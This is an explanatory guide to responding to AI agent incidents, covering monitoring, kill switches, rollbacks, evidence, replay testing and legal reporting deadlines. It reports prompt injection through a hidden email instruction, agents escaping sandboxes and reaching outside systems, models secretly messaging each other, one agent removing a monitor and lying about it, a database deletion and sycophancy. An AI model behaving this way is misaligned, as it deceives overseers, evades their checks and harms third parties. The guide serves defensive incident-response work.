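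When the facts are uncertain, responders should start at the higher level and lower it later. National thresholds for calling on government are separate from these levels, so level 1 means only that the company should have the right phone number to call.

CoSAI makes product managers accountable for defining the severity, impact and priority of playbooks, while the security operations team does the work. This is questionable because a manager whose product goes offline at level 2 has a reason to set a high threshold for level 2. It would be better for a security or risk executive to approve the thresholds.

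### Playbooks

A CoSAI playbook names the type of incident, how to detect it, how to judge its severity, and the steps for containment and recovery. It also includes messages that the company has approved in advance. For playbooks that software can read and partly carry out, CoSAI uses CACAO, an OASIS standard with eight types:

- **Detection** looks for signs of a known threat.
- **Investigation** gathers evidence about its extent and effects.
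- **Mitigation** reduces the harm without fully removing the cause.
- **Remediation** returns systems to normal.
- **Notification** tells staff or outsiders.
- **Prevention** closes a weakness before anyone exploits it.
- **Attack** runs a penetration test or imitates an adversary.
- **Engagement** uses decoys to disrupt or study an intruder.

One playbook can refer to another. The retailer could write a single mitigation playbook for suspending an agent's credentials and refer to it in its playbooks for prompt injections, malfunctions and stolen tokens.

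CoSAI's sample playbook for prompt injection branches by where the hostile text came from. If a user typed it, the system suspends the session and a person reviews the history. If it came from a retrieved document, the system filters or re-ranks the document. If it was in an agent's configuration, the agent goes offline. Every branch ends with an alert to the security team and a record of the incident.

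The retailer's email best fits the sample playbook's branch for retrieved documents. The playbook would filter the email and raise an alert, but it has no step for the hundred records the agent has already sent. The retailer would have to add a check of everything the agent did after reading the email. The playbook also needs technical work before software can run it, because its type, "incident-response", is not one of the eight playbook types, and CoSAI's own list of step types does not include "decision", which the playbook uses.

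Playbook writers can borrow a method from red teams for describing incident types. According to IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*, Scale AI, which tests other companies' agents, starts each project with a list of about 15 categories of harm and writes examples of safe, bad and borderline output for each. The borderline examples would probably help an analyst most, since obvious cases need little guidance.

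### Contracts and the division of duties

CoSAI divides duties between providers, who build and host models and agents, and consumers, who use them or build applications on them. The table separates cloud providers from developers and adds the government. A company that hosts its own models has the duties in both the developer and cloud provider rows.

| Party | Before an incident | During an incident |
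|---|---|---|
| Developer | Tests the model and builds in safeguards | Investigates the model's behaviour and shares timelines and transcripts |
| Deployer | Keeps the inventory, limits permissions and logs actions | Declares the incident, cuts off access and helps its customers |
| Cloud provider | Secures the hosting and agrees which logs to keep | Preserves and supplies the logs, and isolates hosted systems |
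| Government | Publishes guidance and opens reporting channels | Receives reports and shares warnings |

The table creates no obligations, so the deployer has to write them into its contracts. Workshop participants asked for audit rights, notification duties and evidence commitments. The contract should spell these out with details such as a deadline in hours, a contact who answers at night and a list of the logs the supplier will hand over. National Law Review also advises companies to review the terms on cooperation, confidentiality and indemnity. ExecutiveGov reports that the purchasing route can limit access to information during an incident, so a deployer that buys through a reseller should make sure the developer has the same duties.

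The retention period for logs needs particular attention because AI companies can take months to notify the organisations affected by a breach. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one of its agents breached the country's Medicare portal, and Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies in May 2026, according to TechRadar. Many organisations delete logs after 90 days. Under that policy, Australia would have had six days to save the earliest evidence, and the three companies might have had nothing left from May. Keeping access logs for at least six months would have covered both delays.

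An organisation can't rely on a contract if it has no dealings with the developer whose AI agent breaks into its systems. It can at least publish a security contact and make sure someone reads the messages.

### Design requirements from key practices 1 to 4

A person with the authority to stop an agent needs to see what it is doing and have a stop mechanism that works. The first four of the ten October practices cover these preparations. The agencies wrote them for laboratories, but deployers can also use much of them as a design checklist.

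**Practice 1: technical limits.** An agent should have access only to the information, systems and tools its task requires. Where possible, it should run on single-use infrastructure, which the operator discards after the task so that nothing carries over to the next. It should reach only approved network addresses, through a gateway that monitors the traffic. Operators should also restrict any way for its activity to continue after a shutdown, especially channels for copying model weights or running a model unmonitored. National Law Review adds that operators should expect agents to find and exploit setup mistakes frequently. Preventing serious harm should therefore not depend on any single setting. PocketOS relied on the agent's restraint, since the agent's permissions already allowed the deletion.

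**Practice 2, staff readiness,** covers severity scoring, drills, a channel for incoming reports, outside auditors and a structured risk assessment before work begins. One assessment can cover many runs, which saves time, but the plan should state which changes make the assessment out of date, such as a new model, tool or network connection.

**Practice 3: monitoring.** The operator defines what each agent may do and where, then uses fixed rules and live monitors to watch the model, its surrounding software, the host computer and the network. Operators also place canaries, which are decoys such as a file or password that no legitimate task would touch. A deployer whose agent runs at a supplier may see little of the first three of these layers, so it relies more on the logs of its own mailboxes, databases and identity system. It also needs to know what normal behaviour looks like so that it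 can compare the logs against it, as Paul Reid of the security-testing company AttackIQ advises in IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*.

**Practice 4: protection of the monitors.** Agents must have no access to the monitoring processes or their logs. Operators should have humans and AI systems red-team the monitors, and assume that any output a monitor reads might contain an attack on it. A monitor therefore needs its own account, few permissions, and a place to store its records where the agent cannot alter them.

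### A triage example

Even a well-protected monitor produces false alarms. Suppose a company has 1,000,000 agent runs a day, of which 10 are real incidents. Its monitor catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other runs.

- Real incidents flagged: 9
- Harmless runs flagged: 0.1% × 999,990 ≈ 1,000
- Total alerts: about 1,009
- Share of alerts that are real: 9 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

The monitor correctly classifies 99.9% of harmless runs, but only one in 112 of its alerts is correct, because harmless runs are far more common than harmful ones.

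If an analyst needs ten minutes for each alert, reviewing them all takes about 168 hours a day. At six hours of review per shift, that requires 28 analysts every day, or about 40 employees working five-day weeks, before allowing for holidays and sickness. Each analyst would see a real incident about once every three shifts, and after so many false alarms may start to dismiss alerts too quickly.

A monitor that caught all ten incidents would add only one alert a day, while one with a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would cut the daily total to about 109. The company could instead add a second automated check. If it discarded 95% of the false alarms and kept eight of the nine real alerts, about 58 alerts would remain, enough work for two analysts. The company would then miss two incidents a day rather than one, and senior staff should explicitly decide whether to accept that.

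The number of false alerts also depends on whether the monitor counts runs or commands. BeyondTrust found that coding agents sought to run about 1.28 million commands in four weeks in response to some 132,000 requests, or nearly ten per request, according to Lebanon24. If the same false-alarm rate applied to each command instead of each run, the company would face roughly 10,000 false alerts a day.

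Automatic pauses are reasonable if they are narrow. Pausing every flagged run would interrupt about 1,000 harmless runs in a million, which most businesses could tolerate if the runs can resume safely. But the October practices also recommend pausing similar agents, and an alert would arrive on average every 86 seconds. A company that paused all its agents for even two minutes at each alert would barely operate. The wider pause therefore needs a stronger trigger, such as an analyst's confirmation, a cluster of related alerts or a touched canary. For deletions and payments, the system can hold the action until somebody approves it. Brian Golumbeck of the security firm Optiv similarly suggests in IT Brew that the system either block an out-of-scope action or request a decision.

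The tenth incident triggers no alert, however many analysts are on duty. The company will learn of it only if a customer, a supplier or a stranger gets in touch, which is why the incoming reports in practice 2 matter.

Real rates will differ from the example. Lebanon24 reports that one laboratory disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about 43 per million. At that rate, about 38 of the same monitor's 1,038 alerts would be real. The laboratory could count only the incidents it found, and test conditions differ from office work, so a business should measure its own rate before it hires.

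### The dispute over scope

The October practices apply mainly to organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and critics consider this too narrow. The Mitiga co-founder who raised the problem of victims in TechRadar says laboratories' agents reached outside parties including Hugging Face, Services Australia's Medicare portal and 14 systems that installed a malicious software package. None of these victims was training or evaluating an agent at the time. He also notes that practice 6.4 calls for a laboratory to revoke only the credentials it controls, so victims must find and cancel their own.

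Responders may have to classify an incident before anyone knows why the AI agent acted, says a BeyondTrust expert whose article Lebanon24 summarises. He would first ask whose credentials the agent used, because responders do have an identity, its permissions and a record of its actions. Jon Baker of AttackIQ gives an example of the difficulty in IT Brew, saying that an outside attacker working through an AI agent might look much like a company's own agent pushing against its limits.

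There is a good case for the narrower scope. Laboratories work with unreleased agents that may have reduced safeguards, and they can do things that a victim cannot, such as preserving model weights or changing how training resumes after an incident. Guidance for everyone would have left out much of this or made it hard to find. NIST's planned revision of SP 800-61 can cover other kinds of incident.

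The right fix also depends on whether an attacker instructed the agent. A company whose agent obeyed a hidden instruction needs to control what the agent reads, whereas a laboratory whose agent acted on its own may need to change how it trains the agent. The distinction matters for research too. The agencies want voluntary reports to focus on the unsanctioned actions and why they happened, and if those reports included prompt injections, researchers would learn less from them about what agents do uninstructed.

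The critics partly disagree with each other. The Mitiga co-founder faults the practices for leaving identity out of the monitoring layers, while the BeyondTrust expert considers identity their strongest subject, though the practices seldom use the word. According to ExecutiveGov, the document refers to a NIST report on protecting identity tokens. Both men's companies sell security products that would benefit from more attention to identity. Much of the advice in TechRadar for victims, such as cancelling tokens and searching for what the intruder left, is ordinary cyber response, but victims still lack advice on getting evidence from a laboratory.

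The narrow definition suits a document for laboratories and the reports submitted under it. It would be a poor trigger for a company's plan because it depends on whether anyone instructed the agent, which an investigation may take weeks to establish. A company can avoid most of this problem by opening the case and setting its severity based on visible effects, then determining later whether anyone gave the instruction.

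### What companies have in place

Companies express more confidence in finding a misbehaving agent than in judging the damage. IT Brew reports that in a survey of IT leaders by WanAware, which sells monitoring tools, nine in ten believed they could find rogue agents, but only 26% expected to gauge the damage within minutes. The rest would struggle to set a severity level promptly. In a separate Cloud Security Alliance survey, also covered by IT Brew, 65% of enterprises reported at least one agent-related incident that caused harm such as data exposure or disruption, but neither survey tested whether response plans worked.

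Many AI developers already have internal safety teams, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, makes such teams one of four layers of oversight. The signatories agreed to have:

- internal controls that monitor models in training and use, including for hacking and unintended access to other systems;
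- an internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems;
- an independent outside auditor;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the team and the auditor.

The companies agreed to dates at a meeting with administration officials on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees review compliance by then. An auditor who starts in December may therefore have no agreed minimum to audit against for the first month.

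The Accord is voluntary. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Trump called its standards "morally binding", but the text says only that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time", as Crowell & Moring explain. The four layers concern oversight of models and leave the details of incident response to each company, so a signatory could meet every deadline without deciding which employee may shut down an agent outside working hours.

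## Containing the failure, finding the cause and restarting

Whoever has the authority to stop an AI system must also decide how much of it to stop. Blocking one abusive user inconveniences almost nobody else, while withdrawing a model can break every product that depends on it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) groups a developer's options into restrictions on users, on how often a model may run, on its capabilities and on its permitted uses, with shutdown as the last resort. The list draws heavily on earlier work by Shevlane and colleagues, but the paper adds a plan for using it in an incident.

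The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA include cancelling an agent's credentials and pausing similar agents, neither of which is in the 2023 list. These steps matter more now that agents hold their own accounts.

### From blocking a user to withdrawing a model

The table lists the steps from mildest to most severe. The speeds, except for the rollback's, are rough and assume that staff have already built and tested the mechanism.

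| Step | Speed | Cost to users | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a user | Seconds, often automatic | One account stops, sometimes the wrong one | Other accounts, and whatever the user already has |
| Limit a tool | Minutes | One function stops | The agent's other tools, and the fault itself |
| Revoke credentials | Minutes, if the inventory is right | Every service sharing the credential stops | Data already copied, and credentials nobody listed |
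| Pause similar agents | Seconds to minutes, with a central control | All their work waits | Jobs they have started elsewhere |
| Roll back the model | About a day for ChatGPT in 2025 | Users lose the update's improvements | Harm already done, and faults the older version shares |
| Withdraw the model | Minutes to switch off, far longer to replace | Every product built on it stops | Copies outside the developer's control |

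O'Brien and colleagues point out that a developer can disable the account of someone who uses its model to design a dangerous pathogen, but that this comes too late if the design is already circulating. If the developer cannot tell which users are dangerous, it can cut off everyone except a list of approved customers. This limits who is exposed but does not fix the underlying fault. In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, a model hijacks other users' requests, and approved customers still receive unrelated answers to about 15% of their requests after the restriction.

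One control can handle several steps. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). It blocks the credentials the agent needs. Used on the retailer's inbox agent, it would stop further emails without shutting down the rest of the shop.

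O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for mild steps, such as filtering a model's output, and a high one for shutdown. This is sensible as long as the mild step stops the harm. If an agent is copying customer records, a responder who escalates gradually will lose more records with each step that fails to stop it. As with severity levels, it is better to start high and relax later, choosing the mildest step that would stop the harm if the worst plausible explanation were true.

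A developer needs a substitute ready before it takes the severe steps. For customers in fields such as energy or emergency services, the paper suggests writing into the contract that an older model, ordinary software or human operators will take over. It also suggests exempting safety shutdowns from uptime guarantees, so that a developer does not restart a dangerous model to avoid a penalty. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but few businesses depended on either. Withdrawing a model that thousands of companies use would be much harder.

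### When the stop itself fails

On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model bypassed the network filters in its training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* reports that a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. In a statement quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, OpenAI said the failure led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff may have assumed the run was allowed to continue because it had not been stopped automatically.

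A default rule can remove some of that doubt. When a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects its teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also allows up to 30 minutes for issuing an alert, so an agent could run for about an hour before anyone had to pause it. Someone must then confirm that the agent has stopped.

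*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central stop that OpenAI has since built for its research systems. Every research job receives an identity number. Before a model produces any output, the software running it checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. If a person or a monitor cancels the number, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. The stop does not rely on the job's own code, which researchers change often. If Control Room breaks down, it refuses every request, a design engineers call "failing closed".

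The 35 seconds start only when the instruction to stop arrives, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes. The research process may also keep running without the model, so a script an agent has already launched could presumably carry on. Responders would still have to cancel credentials and look for scripts still running. CIOL adds that OpenAI has published neither independent test results nor figures on how often it has used the system.

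### Why nobody can recall released weights

All these steps depend on the developer controlling access to the model. When customers use a model through an API, an interface that sends their requests to the developer's servers, the developer can refuse any request. A developer that publishes the model's weights loses that control, because anyone can download them, run the model on their own hardware and share copies. Taking down the download page does not affect existing copies, and their owners can retrain them to remove safeguards.

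O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework because the restrictions are largely unenforceable for such models. Leaking a model has the same effect as releasing it openly. In another of their scenarios, people use a leaked model to devise prompt injections against a different company's product, and that company has to withdraw its own model.

The developer of an open model can still warn users, publish a repaired version and ask hosting sites to remove the old one. A business that runs the model has more control over its own copy. It can shut that copy down immediately and keep an earlier version so that it can roll back without waiting for a supplier.

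### A rollback with no intruder

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the sequence:

- **Thursday 24 April:** the rollout began, and it finished the next day.
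- **Sunday 27 April:** after two days of watching early use, OpenAI concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation.
- **Monday 28 April:** it started a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

The incident involved no attacker to block or stolen credential to cancel. The prompt change was quick and, according to OpenAI, reduced much of the harm, but the model kept the tendency it had learned in training. The rollback removed the new version, along with the memory improvements and fresher data that OpenAI had wanted from it.

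ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The rollback could not undo the advice users had already received, and neither of OpenAI's statements describes an attempt to find people the advice had hurt. Recovery from an incident like this should include telling users what went wrong and where to get help.

OpenAI had missed warnings before the launch. Automated tests looked good and a small group of trial users liked the update, but some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the user data. It initially judged that several changes, which had each seemed beneficial alone, had combined badly. One rewarded the model for users' thumbs-up ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together, the changes weakened the main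 reward signal that had limited sycophancy.

The main advantage of the rollback was that it did not have to wait for this diagnosis. A rollback requires only a working earlier version and a way to switch to it. But the earlier version may have a milder form of the same fault. OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update, so returning to the old model only contained the problem. The longer repair was to add new tests and let behavioural problems block a launch.

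### Containment inside the agent's own loop

An agent can delete a database in seconds, so a response that takes a day is too slow. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that builds incident response into the agent itself, with no person involved in the response. Developers write rules that each have a trigger, a check and a remedy. In one example, an agent in a simulated home pours coffee over a television that is switched on. The pouring triggers a rule, and the agent checks whether liquid has landed on an appliance. If it has, the remedy is to turn the appliance off and clean up the spill.

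AIR then ends the original task and has the agent use the incident to write a second kind of rule, called a guardrail. The guardrail checks future plans and blocks any that resemble the incident before the agent acts.

Xiao and colleagues tested AIR with OpenAI's GPT-5 on published collections of risky tasks. Adding up their categories gives these totals:

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Contained and repaired | Average time to check | Average time to respond |
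|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 567 | 542 | All 122 that allowed a repair | 7 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Acts in a simulated home | 143 | 143 | 134 | 9 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Uses a web browser | 47 | 44 | 43 | 12 seconds | 26 seconds |

When the researchers removed the written remedies and left the agent to work out its own repair, success fell from 92% to 81% in the home and from 98% to 77% in the browser. The guardrails also reduced incidents on repeated tasks, from 54 to 6 and then to none over three rounds of the same 100 coding tasks.

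These are good results for a first system, but the tests favored it. The researchers wrote the rules by hand from the benchmarks' descriptions of each risk, so AIR was already set up to detect those risks. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead, detection on coding tasks fell to 85%. Neither test shows how AIR would handle an unanticipated failure. Rerunning the same tasks also gives little evidence of how it would perform on new ones, and the researchers do not report how many legitimate plans the guardrails blocked.

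AIR raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, but the browser agent completed only 8 of its 35 tasks. The researchers did not run this test on the coding agent. The checks made safe tasks about 40% slower.

No repair was possible in 18 of the 25 categories of coding risk, including deleting a sensitive file and posting one online. AIR checks for an incident after each action, so it would have detected the deletion of PocketOS's database only after it happened. The new guardrail could at best have prevented a second deletion.

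AIR also relies on the agent that caused the harm to recognise and repair it. That may work when the agent errs by accident, but it is a poor safeguard against an agent that conceals what it did. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied* reports one such case, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra removed a monitoring tool from a user's code and denied it when the user asked. A company could reasonably use something like AIR for frequent, reversible mistakes, and keep a separate monitor and an external way to stop the agent for everything else.

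### What evidence to keep

Practice 5 of the October guidance covers evidence, and practice 6 covers shutdown and the removal of anything the agent left behind. These can conflict, because deleting a misbehaving agent's temporary computer stops the agent but also destroys its files and any record held only there. The single-use infrastructure in practice 1 adds to the problem because it may be deleted automatically. An alert should suspend automatic deletion, and responders should isolate and copy the environment before they rebuild it, provided that copying doesn't prolong the harm.

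Besides the model's weights, environment and written reasoning, National Law Review lists intermediate checkpoints (versions saved during training), network logs, time-stamped and tamper-resistant records of tool calls, and any actions the controls rejected.

Rejected actions are easy to overlook because they did no harm, but they help show what the operator has to fix. An agent that tried six forbidden connections before finding an open one calls for a different fix from an agent that stumbled on the opening at its first attempt.

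The practices call for people to verify the key facts, and for models from outside the original model's family to cross-check them. Related models may share a blind spot or even cooperate. Tom's Hardware reports that the OpenAI models behind the July intrusion at Hugging Face had inadvertently learned in training to communicate with each other, and had left each other messages since May. Using a model from another developer reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since different developers' models can make the same mistakes. Using one also means showing sensitive logs to an outside system, unless investigators can run the model on their own machines.

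Investigators should also check whether similar agents were involved in the incident and whether they have the same weakness in their controls. To do this, they need a practical definition of "similar", which at the retailer would cover any agent that uses the same model, reads outside email or shares the inbox agent's credentials.

### Three kinds of cause

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapted methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields, where investigators expect an accident to have a chain of causes. They sort the causes of an agent incident into three types, all of which plausibly contributed to the retailer's leak.

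| Type of cause | What it covers | In the retailer's leak | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and methods, standing instructions, the software around the model | No filter caught the hidden text | Design documents, change logs, records from each component |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information the agent met | A hostile email reached an agent with access to customer records | The user's request, outside content, tool permissions and errors |
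| Cognitive errors | Mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | The agent treated text in an email as an instruction | The model's reasoning, answers and actions |

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe errors visible in an agent's behaviour, without assuming that the agent thinks like a person. They give another reason to distrust a model's written reasoning, which does not always match the process that produced the answer.

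The framework is most useful for finding more than one repair. If investigators stop at "the model misunderstood the email", the retailer will wait for its supplier to improve the model. The other two rows suggest fixes it can start the same day, such as filtering incoming mail and limiting the number of records the agent may read. The same applies to PocketOS, where mismatched credentials and blanket deletion rights created the conditions for the agent's bad decision.

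Public information is rarely enough for this kind of analysis. Ezell and colleagues tried it on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions extract confidential data. They could name a likely cause of each type. But without the logs they could not tell whether the model failed to recognise the instructions as hostile or recognised them and complied anyway, and these two faults would need different repairs.

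Besides the records in Lambros's reproducibility envelope, investigators need to know the state of each tool before, during and after the incident. Some of this information may have been deleted or never stored. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements with some approved customers to store nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues recommend longer storage for agents that make purchases, use people's accounts or help with financial decisions. A deployer with a zero-retention agreement should keep its own logs.

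### How many replays are enough

Once engineers have a suspected cause and a repair, they usually rerun the task to see whether the fault returns. Since a model's output varies from run to run, the question is how many clean reruns are enough. If the fault appears with probability *p* in each run, the probability of seeing it at least once in *n* replays is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For a fault that occurs in 1 run in 200, *p* is 0.005:

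- 20 replays: 1 − 0.995^20 ≈ 10%
- 200 replays: 1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 63%
- 600 replays: 1 − 0.995^600 ≈ 95%

Twenty clean replays are weak evidence that a repair worked, because an unrepaired system would pass the same test nine times out of ten. Good evidence requires about 600. In general, *n* clean replays rule out, with 95% confidence, only fault rates above about 3/*n*. By the same rule, AIR's 85 safe tasks without a false alarm are compatible with an actual false-alarm rate as high as 3.5%.

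The calculation assumes the true rate is 1 in 200. If the company has seen the fault once in 200 runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 36. At the low end, 600 replays would probably not reproduce the fault.

It also assumes that the replays are independent of each other and resemble the incident. The replays are not independent if engineers fix the random seed (the number that determines a model's chance choices) or if a cache returns stored answers, and the engineers may then have run one test 600 times. Reusing the original seed can help to reproduce an incident, but testing a repair requires varied seeds.

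Making the replay resemble the incident is harder. The incident may have depended on a long session, a full mailbox or a web page that has since changed, and some models may behave differently when the setting looks like a test. Engineers can check the resemblance by replaying the unrepaired version first, which should show the fault about three times in 600 runs. If the fault never appears, the replay probably differs from the incident in some important way, and a clean result for the repaired version is weak evidence that the repair worked.

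Saved intermediate states reduce the work because the team can replay the agent from just before the mistake instead of rerunning the whole task. If the agent goes wrong one time in five from that point, 14 replays have about a 95% chance of reproducing the failure at least once. These replays test only one route to the failure, so the team should still run some complete tasks.

Practice 7 recommends a different kind of replay, which feeds the recorded incident to the strengthened controls to verify that they would have caught it. One run is enough to test a fixed rule because the recording stays the same, but a monitor that is itself an AI model needs several because its results can vary on the same input. In tests that Axios describes, Anthropic ran its monitor ten times on each of 40 specially designed simulated attacks. The monitor missed 20 every time, caught 8 every time and caught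 the other 12 only in some trials, so a single success on one of those 12 would have given false reassurance.

### Restarting

Under Practice 7, operators should rebuild from verified versions of everything the agent could have altered: the weights, the surrounding code, the packaged software and the tool settings. A version is verified if the operator can show that it has not changed since before the incident. The most recent backup may not qualify, because the agent could have altered files days before anyone noticed.

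Before restarting, the operator patches or reports the weaknesses that the agent exploited. It then tests the monitors, logs, network restrictions, permissions and stop mechanism. The stop mechanism needs a real test because OpenAI's failed in September when staff were relying on it. Finally, the operator records who decided to restart and what risk they accepted.

The replay figures can help with that decision. After 600 clean replays, a fault could still affect up to 0.5% of runs. That is as many as 5,000 faults a day for a company with a million daily runs. If the company restarts with 1,000 runs a day, it would face up to about five, and it can examine each one before adding more runs. This gradual restart works for mistakes that the company can reverse. For a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe, O'Brien and colleagues want an extremely high bar for restarting, with outside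 auditors and red teams involved, and they accept that some models should never return.

Incidents during training need extra care, because the model may learn from both the incident and the response to it. Suppose an agent reaches the right answer by breaking out of its test environment. If the training system scores only the answer, it rewards the escape, and continuing the run would make another escape more likely. Penalising the model whenever its written reasoning mentions escaping can also backfire. Ezell and colleagues cite research by Baker and colleagues in which strong pressure of this sort led models to hide the bad behaviour instead of giving it up.

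The agencies use "training-safe recovery" to mean avoiding both outcomes. A developer might return to a checkpoint from before the incident, remove the affected runs from the training material and close the route by which the model was rewarded for escaping. It should also keep at least one monitor whose judgments never feed into training, so that the model cannot learn to pass its checks.

OpenAI stated the conditions for some of its 2026 restarts more clearly than for others. After the Hugging Face intrusion, it kept many projects involving Astra suspended until they met requirements for isolation, reduced privileges, security logging and simulated attacks, as TechSpot reported in August. Outsiders could at least ask whether a project had met them. In late September, OpenAI said that it would resume training its latest models "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards",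 according to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, a condition that nobody else could check. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, as The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports. Cutting the connection was a strong containment measure, but it does not show that the models had lost the tendency to look for a way out.

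OpenAI gave more detail about another model, which it had withdrawn from internal use. That model had hacked its way onto the internet and publicly posted benchmark results, against instructions, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained this one to do better. It also added a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it for the user to inspect. After testing these changes, it restored limited internal access. The training addressed a likely cause, and limiting access reduced the number of people and systems that would be exposed if the training or the monitor failed.

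## Whom to tell, and how soon

If an agent has entered a company's database, that company needs to know within hours, even though finding the cause and testing a repair can take weeks. The last three of the ten October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA cover reporting. Practice 8 deals with affected parties and business partners, practice 9 with government and practice 10 with the public. The agencies want operators to apply all the practices throughout an incident, so reporting should start while responders are still containing the damage.

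### What each audience needs first

| Audience | Needs at once | Can wait |
|---|---|---|
| Affected parties | Which system the agent reached, when, through which account, and what to shut off | The cause and the full transcripts |
| Suppliers | A request to keep logs and cancel credentials | Lessons for their own products |
| Customers | Whether to stop using the product | The technical explanation |
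| Authorities | What has happened, how serious it looks and whom to call | The root cause and the final number of victims |
| The public | Whether they need to do anything, and when the next update will come | The full review |

According to National Law Review, the affected parties in practice 8 include third parties whose systems the agent exploited on the way to its final target. Suppose an agent breaks into a small web-hosting company and uses the company's server to attack a bank. Even if the bank blocks the attack, the hosting company may still have the agent's tools on its server without knowing it.

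Under Practice 8, the operator should also share timelines and transcripts with the affected parties' responders. The operator can send transcripts after the first call, since someone must check them for other people's passwords and personal data. Lessons for model developers, evaluators and infrastructure providers can be sent even later.

National Law Review's *Cyber Incident Response* reports that many contracts with business customers require notice within 24 to 72 hours. It adds that a notice with few facts and no timetable can do more harm than good. A short first notice should therefore include the time of the next one.

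Under practice 9, the operator first meets its legal duties, including any required reports to CISA and law enforcement. It then voluntarily sends details of the agent's behaviour, including near misses, to CAISSI and the NSA's AI security centre.

The Vanguard USA reports that Practice 10 calls for public disclosure, where appropriate, as early as feasible. Organisations should usually tell affected parties first, because a public announcement could alert other intruders to a weakness that the victim has not yet fixed. *Keeping Communications Credible After a Cyber Attack* (Fogg and MacMichael, 2026) recommends that the public statement set out what the organisation knows, what it does not know and what it is doing to find out. It also warns against early reassurance. A company that announces on the first day that no customer data has leaked may have to retract the claim a few days later.

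### The legal deadlines

The table lists the main duties as they stand in December 2026. "Frontier" laws cover developers of the most capable models.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Theft of model weights or loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises that risk | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | 1 January 2026 |
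| New York RAISE Act | A critical safety incident at a large frontier developer | 72 hours | State oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority, or in some cases the EU's AI Office | 2 August 2026, but the main high-risk rules start later |
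| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident involving the model | Without undue delay; the code of practice sets 2 to 15 days | AI Office | 2 August 2025 |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | A personal-data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware | Data protection authority | 2018 |
| US critical infrastructure law (CIRCIA) | A substantial cyber incident; a ransom payment | 72 hours after reasonable belief; 24 hours after payment | CISA | Not yet |
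| US defence contracting rules | A cyber incident at a covered contractor | 72 hours | Department of War | Already |
| US securities rules | A cyber incident that a listed company judges material to investors | Four business days after that judgment | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in a public filing | Already |

Illinois has a similar frontier law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Developers should not assume that meeting one state's reporting terms satisfies another's, since California allows 15 days and New York allows three.

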